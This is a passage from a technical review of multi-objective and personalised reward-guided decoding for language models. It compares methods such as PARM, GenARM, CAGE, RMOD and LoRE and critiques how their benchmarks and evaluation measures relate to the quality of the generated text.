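θ₀ stands for the reward model's original parameters, s is a scaling factor, and A and B are narrow matrices that stay the same for every user. W is a small square matrix in the middle. In the experiments, one 4×4 block of W was the same for all preference vectors, and a simple linear function calculated another from the user's weights.

PARM also runs faster than GenARM because it needs only one reward model. With three objectives, PARM generated 512 tokens in 39.0 seconds, compared with 48.4 for GenARM. The saving was modest because the base model was much larger than the reward models and accounted for most of the computation.

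The experiments are weaker evidence that separate training caused GenARM's mismatch. MOD also combines separately trained models, yet its mean inner product on Alpaca-7B was 2.15, compared with GenARM's 0.80. When Lin and colleagues replaced PARM's adapter with a simpler one that also takes the weights as input, the mean inner product fell from 2.59 to 1.62, below MOD's, so the adapter's design matters as well as joint training. PARM also trained for two passes through the data, while each of GenARM's reward models trained for one.

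### Later comparisons that disagree

Two papers from 2026 repeated the Alpaca-7B comparison and added new methods. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, argue that PARM still produces mismatches because its adapter mixes up features that all objectives share with features specific to one. Their method extracts only shared features, h, from the text, then scales and shifts them by amounts calculated from the user's weights:

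h′ = (1 + γ) · h + η

Here γ and η depend on the weights and on short descriptions of the objectives. The training adds a loss on pairs labelled according to the weighted total of their scores.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, propose CAGE, which the next part explains.

| Method | Hypervolume, Xie and colleagues | Mean inner product, Xie and colleagues | Hypervolume, Chen and colleagues | Mean inner product, Chen and colleagues |
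|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 88.73 | 2.36 | 114.05 | 0.513 |
| GenARM | 97.68 | 1.78 | 110.66 | 0.506 |
| PARM | 108.95 | 2.75 | 102.64 | 0.502 |
| UniARM | 129.16 | 3.58 | – | – |
| CAGE | – | – | 261.26 | 0.795 |

The results in *UniARM* support the original ranking, but GenARM's mean inner product was 1.78, more than twice the 0.80 reported in *PARM*, while its hypervolume hardly changed. This difference may be partly because Xie and colleagues limited answers to 512 tokens rather than 1,024. Much of PARM's apparent advantage in following the weights may therefore depend on details of the setup.

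The order reversed in the comparison by Chen and colleagues. PARM came last on both measures, although the three older methods were almost tied on mean inner product. The gap was wider with Alpaca-65B, where GenARM scored 262.23 and 0.722 and PARM scored 221.96 and 0.657. These scores can't be compared with those in the other papers because the scales clearly differ. Chen and colleagues also left out the most extreme weight settings and always chose the most probable token when generating text.

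The newly proposed method ranked first in all three papers, which is a reason for caution because researchers usually know how to get the best out of their own method and may spend less effort on the others. The experiments in *UniARM* also show only that the scores improved, without measuring whether features became less mixed up, and the training labels apparently came from the same reward models used for scoring.

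### Objectives as players in a game

CAGE is based on common agency, an economic model in which several parties offer payments to influence one agent. The language model is the agent, and each objective is a player with its own reward for every candidate token. For each token, a player offers an incentive between zero and its reward for that token multiplied by the user's weight for that objective. The model then raises the probability of tokens with large total incentives, subject to a KL penalty.

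Each player's payoff is its weighted reward minus the incentive it offered, averaged over the model's choices. A player therefore has a reason to offer less when others already promote the tokens it favours. For every token in the response, a program adjusts the offers in turn until they settle. CAGE needs no training of its own because it uses GenARM's reward models.

Chen and colleagues criticise earlier methods for reducing several objectives to one weighted total. But one of their theorems shows that the outcome of the game also maximises a weighted total of the rewards, minus penalties for moving away from the base model and for making any candidate token much less likely. CAGE therefore doesn't solve the problem of units. Doubling one reward model's scores would still make its objective count for more at the same stated weights.

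Stronger guidance may also explain part of CAGE's lead. CAGE defines each reward as a reward model's log-probability for a token minus the base model's. In the same terms, GenARM's score with β = 1 is twice the base model's log-probability plus the weighted rewards. With two objectives and default settings, CAGE's score, leaving aside the penalty for unlikely tokens, is the base model's log-probability plus five times the weighted rewards, so the rewards count ten times as much relative to the base model in CAGE as in GenARM.

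In a test on fewer weight settings, Chen and colleagues reduced CAGE's guidance strength to a quarter of the default, and its hypervolume was still 218.78. By the same calculation, the reduced guidance is still 2.5 times as strong as GenARM's, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the game. Running GenARM at matching strengths would show this.

CAGE's advantage nearly disappeared with three objectives. Over 31 weight settings, it raised hypervolume from 7.17 to 7.26 and mean inner product from 0.684 to 0.723. It did much better than GenARM when users balanced helpfulness against humour, but worse when they balanced harmlessness against humour, where mean inner product fell from 0.907 to 0.810. CAGE was also slower, taking 67 seconds per prompt in the two-objective test, compared with 22 for GenARM and 14 for PARM.

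### Requested and delivered levels of an attribute

A more direct test is to request a certain level of an attribute and measure the level in the output. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, did this for rewriting. They measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length with fixed formulas instead of reward models, and scaled each from 0 to 1. Each request specified changes to three of the four attributes, with words such as "slightly" or "much" to indicate the size of each change.

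The error has two parts. Miscalibration is how far the text misses the target along the requested direction, as a share of the requested change. Side effects are the movement in other directions, as a share of the total movement.

Suppose a user wants reading difficulty to rise from 0.3 to 0.6 while formality stays at 0.4, and the rewrite scores 0.5 on both. The distance from the target is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. Miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.3, or 33%, because reading difficulty fell 0.1 short of the requested 0.3 increase. Reading difficulty rose by 0.2 and formality by 0.1, a total distance of about 0.22, so side effects are 0.1 / 0.22, or about 45%.

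On 2,048 requests, Llama-3.3-70B's median distance from the target was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. Its median side-effect share was 0.718, so the text typically moved about as far in unwanted directions as in the requested one. Larger models were better calibrated, but their side effects were only slightly smaller.

Some of these side effects followed patterns in ordinary writing. When asked only to make a text harder to read, the model also made it more formal. It did worse on requests that went against this pattern. The median distance from the target was 0.535 when users wanted a text that was harder to read but less formal, or the reverse, and 0.404 when they wanted both attributes to change in the same direction. A user with an unusual combination of preferences is likely to get a poorer match, even if the request is possible.

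More detailed prompts reduced miscalibration but left large side effects. Best-of-N reduced both. With only four samples, Llama-3.1-8B had a median distance from the target of 0.404, lower than the 0.429 for a single response from GPT-4.1. But each doubling of N reduced the distance by at most 0.031. Chang and colleagues chose the sample measured as closest to the target, so the experiment shows that the model can write better matches but not that a reward model would select them.

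Retraining the 8B model to reduce this distance, using only reading difficulty and formality, cut the average distance from 0.300 to 0.119, compared with 0.210 for best-of-128. Side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The original model's side-effect score was low partly because it copied the source text unchanged for 13% of requests, which avoids side effects but doesn't do what the user asked.

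These experiments tested prompts, best-of-N and retraining, but not decoding with weights. The closest measurement for GenARM and CAGE is the range of average rewards each method covered as the weights changed. Chen and colleagues found that GenARM covered 78% of the two methods' combined range for harmlessness, 92% for humour and 99% for helpfulness, while CAGE covered all of it. A wide range shows that the weights have an effect, but not that changing a weight from 0.5 to 0.6 has about the same effect as changing it from 0.6 to 0.7. Weights also don't specify how harmless, funny or helpful an output should be, so researchers would have to decide what output a user should expect from a weight of 0.7 before they could run a test like the one for rewriting.

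### Decoding when the weights are unknown

Many users couldn't say whether they want 0.6 or 0.7 of their answer's value to come from helpfulness. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, therefore designed a method, RMOD, that needs no stated weights. It looks for the response that does best under the least favourable weights:

maximise over responses, minimise over weights: λ · (w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …) − KL divergence

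V₁, V₂ and so on are the predicted final rewards for each objective, w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, and λ sets the guidance strength.

RMOD generates text in blocks of several tokens, one at a time. For each block, the base model generates multiple candidates, and a value function for each objective scores them. Starting from equal weights, RMOD repeatedly lowers the weights of objectives with high predicted rewards, which raises the other weights. It then keeps the candidate with the highest weighted total.

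Suppose one block has predicted rewards of 6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and another has 3 and 2.5. With equal weights, the first block scores 3.5 and the second scores 2.75. RMOD instead uses the least favourable weights, which here put everything on safety because both blocks score lower on it, so it picks the second block.

Son and colleagues report higher worst-case rewards and win rates than competing methods on tasks with up to ten objectives. Improving the worst-case reward makes sense for an objective such as safety, which should never fall below a certain level whatever else the user wants.

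RMOD depends even more than GenARM on comparable units, because it favours whichever objective has the lowest score. If one reward model scores from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10, the first objective will usually score lower, and RMOD will favour it even when it isn't being neglected. RMOD also treats an objective the user doesn't care about the same way as a neglected one. Someone who wants a plain answer about tax could get one chosen for its jokes because humour had the lowest score.

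## Personal reward models that rank well and write badly

RMOD deals with unstated preferences by guarding against the worst case. A decoder can instead learn what a user wants from choices that user has made. In personalised reward-guided decoding, a developer asks people to choose between pairs of responses and trains a reward model on their choices. Most of the reward model is the same for everyone, but a small part differs between users and is fitted to a few choices from each new user. The resulting reward model then guides a base model that all users share.

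LoRE, one of the methods discussed below, computes several basic scores for each response and gives every user a set of weights for combining them:

r(user, x, y) = w₁ · R₁(x, y) + w₂ · R₂(x, y) + …

Suppose R₁ is high for short responses and R₂ is high for detailed ones. A short response scores 3 on R₁ and 1 on R₂, and a long response scores 1 on R₁ and 4 on R₂. If R₁ has a weight of 0.8 and R₂ a weight of 0.2, the short response scores higher overall, 2.6 to 1.6. If the weights are swapped, the long one scores higher, 3.4 to 1.4. A user who keeps choosing short responses will therefore end up with a high w₁, the weight on R₁. In practice, training determines the basic scores, which may not have such clear meanings.

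Researchers are still developing methods of this kind, such as *CARD* (2026). Researchers usually judge a personal reward model by how well it predicts a user's choices between finished responses. But a reward model that predicts these choices well can still lead the decoder to produce text unlike anything the user would have written.

### PAD's early results

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, reported early success with personalised decoding. Their reward model reads a description of the user's preferences, rather than a record of choices, and converts it into weights. Each candidate token v then gets the following score:

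score(v) = log p(v) + β · [ w₁φ₁(v) + w₂φ₂(v) + … ]

Here p is the base model's probability, β is the guidance strength, and the φ terms are token features the reward model learned from preference data. A new description changes only the weights, so the method can handle preferences that weren't in its training data.

By GPT-4's ratings, prompting Llama-3-8B for the desired qualities achieved most of PAD's improvement over the unsteered base model. GPT-4 compared responses from each method with the unsteered model's. When the methods aimed for helpfulness, harmlessness or humour separately, PAD's win rate averaged 84%, against 78% for prompting. When they aimed for all three at once, the win rates were 78% and 76%. On a second set of prompts, PAD led by 80% to 75% for separate qualities and by 69% to 60% for all three at once.

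PAD could also steer too strongly. As β increased, its scores for helpfulness and harmlessness rose and then fell. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to moving too far from the base model's core knowledge.

The users in these experiments were simulated from descriptions of preferences, such as a preference for expert or creative answers. A judge given a simulated user's preference for humour can check whether an answer contains jokes, but not whether a real person would find them funny.

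### Three ways to measure personal fit

In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) used three measures to follow the process from users' choices to the finished text.

Reward-model accuracy is the share of a user's held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred response a higher score than the rejected one. Policy accuracy applies the same test to the score that the decoder uses, which is the ARGS score added up over the response:

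S(y) = sum over tokens of [ log p(token) + λ · r(token) ]

Reward-model accuracy and policy accuracy can disagree because S also includes the base model's log-probabilities. Suppose the base model's total log-probability is 6 higher for the rejected response, while the reward model's total is 2 higher for the preferred one. At λ = 1, S is still 4 higher for the rejected response. The reward terms can differ too, since reward-model accuracy uses one score for a complete response and policy accuracy adds up scores for every token.

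Unlike the first two measures, the third requires the model to write. It compares the model's text with what the user wrote for the same prompt. Rezk and colleagues mainly report ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. It is usually twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two texts, often multiplied by 100. If a researcher's title is "Learning to Rank with Few Labels" and the model writes "Sorting Documents from Few Labels", the titles share two words and have eleven in total, so ROUGE-1 is 4/11, or about 36 after multiplying by 100.

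The experiments used three datasets. Each has one group of users for training the shared part of the reward model and a second group for testing how well the model adapts to new users.

| Dataset | What users chose between | Training users | New users | Average choices per new user | Parameters in base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | Summaries of Reddit posts | 10 | 31 | 100 | 135 million to 1.7 billion |
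| PRISM | Chatbot replies | 1,232 | 139 | 14.5 | 0.5 to 7 billion |
| Pref-LaMP | Titles of research papers | 485 | 126 | 49.2 | 0.5 to 7 billion |

TLDR is the simplest dataset, because its users follow one of two styles. PRISM records the choices of people with much more varied tastes. Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and titles to compare generated titles with the originals. The preferred title in each pair is the researcher's own, and the rejected one comes from another paper with a similar abstract.

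### Accuracy before and after adding the base model

On TLDR, reward-model accuracy predicted policy accuracy poorly. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order, was 0.31 for the smallest base model and 0.08 and 0.09 for the larger two. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.31 means that the two measures ordered a pair the same way about 65% of the time, and 0.08 means about 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

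LoRE was the exception. Its reward model predicted 82.6% of choices, and its policy accuracy was about 81% with all three base models, compared with 62% to 65% for the base models alone. This is good evidence that a personal reward can change a decoder's ranking in the intended direction. Among the other seven methods with results on both measures, a more accurate reward model was, if anything, associated with lower policy accuracy with the largest base model. The method with the more accurate reward model also had the higher policy accuracy in only 5 of the 21 pairs.

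Several methods scored below the unguided base model, but part of that shortfall may come from how Rezk and colleagues define the scores. They use the average log-probability per token for the unguided model and a total for the guided ones. Suppose one summary has 10 tokens with an average log-probability of −2, and another has 20 tokens with an average of −1.5. The longer summary has the higher average, but the shorter one has the higher total (−20 against −30).

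With the smallest base model, GenARM (the decoder that uses token-level rewards) and a second non-personal method had policy accuracies of 53.06% and 53.05%, while the unguided model had 62%. The two methods may have scored so closely because tuning gave both rewards almost no weight. If so, 53% would be the fairer baseline for that model, and LoRE's lead would be even larger.

LoRE did not do as well on PRISM, where its policy accuracy was about 57%. A general reward model trained on everyone's data predicted choices there with 77.9% accuracy, better than any personal reward model. VPL, another personal method, was almost 10 points less accurate at predicting choices than the general model but had about the same policy accuracy. Across methods, tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.29.

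The PRISM comparison used one pair per new user, 139 in total, so each score has a margin of error of about seven or eight points. On the full test set, the general reward model scored 64.5% and the best personal one 62.7%. The personal methods did not beat the general model, but they trailed it by less than the main comparison suggests.

These results conflict with the papers that introduced some of the methods. Rezk and colleagues point to missing comparisons with general reward models, different choices of data and published code that doesn't reproduce the reported results. For example, the original tests of PReF used a version of PRISM in which GPT-4o-mini simulated 50 users' preferences for every pair of responses. However, Rezk and colleagues had to modify PReF to score single responses, and they trained a variant of LoRE without the pretrained reward model that LoRE normally starts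 from. Some methods may therefore have performed worse than their developers' versions would have.

### Better rankings and worse titles

Pref-LaMP tests whether better ranking by the decoder leads to better writing. The table shows results with a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The win rate is the share of a method's titles that its own reward model scored higher than the unguided model's titles.

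| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy | Win rate by its own reward model | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | – | – | – | 44.9 |
| General reward | 85.0% | 68.3% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| General reward, averaged over tokens | 84.7% | 78.0% | 89.4% | 36.4 |
| GenARM | 83.9% | 71.3% | 100% | 43.3 |
| LoRE | 65.6% | 69.7% | 73.8% | 45.1 |
| LoRE, alternating training | 85.0% | 65.8% | 96.3% | 39.7 |
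| MPU-Avg | 67.3% | 63.2% | 70.1% | 45.2 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | 75.7% | – | 45.6 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | – | – | 46.8 |

A general reward model that averages its scores over all tokens had the highest policy accuracy. The decoder's score ranked the researcher's own title first 78% of the time, but the titles the decoder wrote were much less like the researcher's than those from the unguided model.

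A ranking test can miss this problem because people wrote both titles in every pair. Suppose a reward model has learned to favour technical terms from the abstract. This helps it pick the right title for a paper on graph networks over the title of a similar paper. But a decoder that maximises the same reward at every token might write "Graph Node Graph Network Node Classification". No researcher would choose such a title, so the reward model was never tested on one.

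LoRE, MPU-Avg (a simple method with a small network for each user) and the general reward had almost identical ROUGE-1 scores, although their reward-model accuracies differed by up to 19 points. The rewards may have had little effect on the wording, because Rezk and colleagues chose each method's guidance strength partly by its ROUGE-1 score, which could have given an unhelpful reward a small weight. The similar scores therefore don't rule out that a better reward model could help.

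Some methods also trained unreliably. The standard deviation of ROUGE-1 across runs was 9.4 points for the alternating version of LoRE and 14.9 for VPL, so some runs probably produced normal titles while others failed badly.

Across all the methods and four model sizes, none of the three measures (reward-model accuracy, policy accuracy and win rate) predicted which method would write titles most similar to the reference titles. Their Kendall's tau with ROUGE-1 was between −0.19 and −0.02.

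The win rates were especially misleading. GenARM beat the unguided model in every comparison when its own reward model scored the titles, yet its titles were slightly less similar to the researchers' own than the unguided model's were. Titles from the ordinary general reward, LoRE and MPU-Avg were almost equally similar to the researchers' own, but their win rates were 99.9%, 73.8% and 70.1%. Those differences probably come more from using different reward models to score the titles than from the titles themselves.

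### What paper titles can measure

Pref-LaMP's ranking test measures little of a researcher's taste, because the rejected title belongs to a different paper. A reward model can often identify it by checking which title fits the abstract, without knowing anything about the researcher. This may be why general reward models reached 85% accuracy and personal ones did no better. A better test would compare two titles for the same paper. Rezk and colleagues tried using a language model to write the rejected titles, but simple classifiers could detect the machine-written ones without learning anyone's preferences.

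Personal reward models may therefore rank well on Pref-LaMP because ranking there depends on matching topics, and write badly because writing depends on choosing words. The ranking test hardly measures whether a model has learned a researcher's taste, so the results don't show that a model can learn that taste and still fail to write to it.

ROUGE-1 also penalises a good synonym as much as a mistake, but this can't explain all of the quality loss. BERTScore, which compares texts by their representations in a language model, fell from 70.3 without guidance to 68.3 with the token-averaged reward. That drop is substantial given that every method tested at this size scored between 66.7 and 71.1.

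Titles also show only a narrow range of a person's preferences. They can show a fondness for questions or colons, but not whether someone wants a gentle tone, a long explanation or a direct answer. Co-authors and the habits of a field also influence titles. A method that fails to imitate a user's titles might still learn that the user dislikes long emails.

### Examples in the prompt

The simplest personalization method Rezk and colleagues tested was in-context learning. They put eight of a researcher's earlier pairs in the prompt, each with its abstract and its preferred and rejected titles, and asked the model to write a new title. They chose the pairs at random in one version and used a program to retrieve relevant ones in the other. The table shows the ROUGE-1 scores.

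| Parameters in base model | Unguided | Best reward-guided method | Random examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.3 | 41.4 | 38.2 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 45.5 | 43.1 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 44.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 45.5 | 46.0 | 47.4 | 48.9 |

Examples in the prompt barely helped the smallest models or made them worse, but they gave the best results at three and seven billion parameters. With the largest model, retrieved examples scored about three points higher than LoRE, the best reward-guided method. LoRE scored only 0.01 points higher than the general reward model. Prompting was also hard to beat with activation steering.

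This comparison favours examples as the base model grows, because a larger model can make better use of its prompt, while Rezk and colleagues kept the reward model at half a billion parameters. The experiment doesn't show how a seven-billion-parameter reward model would have performed, or whether examples would keep their lead with base models larger than seven billion parameters.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from personalization. Eight titles show the model how this researcher writes titles, but also what titles in the field generally look like. The comparison doesn't include examples from a different researcher in the same field, which would separate the two effects.

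Raw examples may not be the best way to use a prompt either. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, convert a user's choices into short descriptions. For each earlier prompt, their program searches a list of 42 attributes, such as "concise" and "empathetic", for a set A that increases the following difference:

log p(preferred response | prompt, A) − log p(rejected response | prompt, A)

The program adds one attribute at a time and normally stops at three. When the user writes a new prompt, it finds the most similar earlier prompt and adds that prompt's attributes to the new one.

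On PRISM, EXACT correctly predicted 65.9% to 66.6% of users' choices with three base models. Putting the user's whole history in the prompt was right for 54.8% to 59.3% of choices, and training a separate reward model for each user was right for 49.6% to 58.9%. On Reddit summaries, the personal reward model slightly outperformed EXACT with one of the base models.

Yu and colleagues argue that one profile per user is too rigid because preferences change with the task. One person in their data preferred numbered steps for cooking lasagne but prose for advice on last-minute studying. Two choices are too few to establish a pattern, but EXACT also did worse when it used the same attributes for all of a user's prompts. Preferences that change with the task could help explain why retrieved examples worked better than random ones on Pref-LaMP.

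Yu and colleagues also compared each method's summaries with those from the unsteered base model. Gemini-3-Flash, which was given each user's past choices, preferred EXACT's summaries in 72% to 78% of cases and the personal reward method's in 64% to 71%. The test covered only ten users and 150 prompts per base model, so the smallest gap between the two methods, less than one point with Qwen2.5-7B, is too small to show a real difference. The judge also had to infer the users' tastes, much as the methods did.

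### Whether a better benchmark predicts better text

*Personalized RewardBench* takes a more favorable view of ranking tests. Each of its pairs contains two responses to the same question, which differ in whether they meet a list of that user's needs. Human raters gave the preferred responses at least 4.8 out of 5 for meeting those needs and the rejected ones about 1.5. The rejected responses still scored between 4.3 and 4.7 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. The pairs therefore isolate personal preference much better than Pref-LaMP's titles do, although the preferred responses were also slightly better in general.

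To check whether accuracy on the benchmark predicts better writing, the paper used six general reward models to choose among 16 responses from a small Qwen model. A larger model then scored the chosen responses against each user's needs. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and response quality was 0.26, compared with 0.09 for two earlier benchmarks. When the reward models guided retraining, the correlation was 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for the earlier benchmarks.

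The paper calls this a strong correlation and the benchmark a faithful predictor, which is too generous. With only six reward models, a rank correlation must be above about 0.8 to be statistically significant. The paper also reports narrow margins of error for each model's accuracy, but these don't make up for having so few models to compare.

The benchmark could also mislead a developer choosing an individual reward model. InternLM2-7B was among the most accurate models and selected the best responses, but InternLM2-1.8B selected the second best despite having the lowest accuracy of the six in every subject area.

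### Choosing among finished responses

Rezk and colleagues left out best-of-N because they considered it too slow for personalised writing. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tested it in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, using Qwen2.5-7B on nine datasets, including one of scholarly titles. They sampled 64 responses per prompt and compared each with a reference they describe as the user's own text.

The closest of the 64 responses was much more similar to the user's text than a single response was. Selecting with the best of four general reward models achieved at most 23% of this improvement, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets.

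Ma and colleagues conclude that the base model can already write personalised responses and that the hard part is selecting them. Part of the improvement would appear even if the model knew nothing about the user, because the closest of 64 attempts is bound to be closer than a typical one. Selecting that attempt also required the user's text, which wouldn't exist in real use.

They therefore trained a small ranker to find such responses without seeing the user's text. It takes as input the base model's internal representations of the prompt, the user's profile and the response. They trained it on the base model's responses, each labelled with its similarity to the user's text by ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Unlike the reward models on Pref-LaMP, it was trained on the kind of text it would later rank.

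The ranker beat all four general reward models on every dataset and generally improved as the number of responses grew. A much larger reward model trained on the same data did even better. A scorer that has information about the user can improve the output, at least when it chooses among finished responses.

The same ranker was less useful for guiding generation. When the base model was uncertain about the next token, the decoder calculated how the ranker's score would change and adjusted the token probabilities to match. On short texts and long answers, this method was about as good on average as choosing the best of two to four finished responses. It beat the best of 64 only for tweets, and it did worse than a single ordinary response for news headlines.

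Ma and colleagues trained and tested the ranker on ROUGE-L, which could exaggerate its success. But the ranker also scored highest on BLEU, a different measure of shared phrases, for all nine datasets. The two measures chose the same best response for only 12% to 37% of prompts, so the ranker hadn't simply learned what ROUGE-L rewards. Both measures still depend on shared wording, and Ma and colleagues leave a study with human readers for future work.
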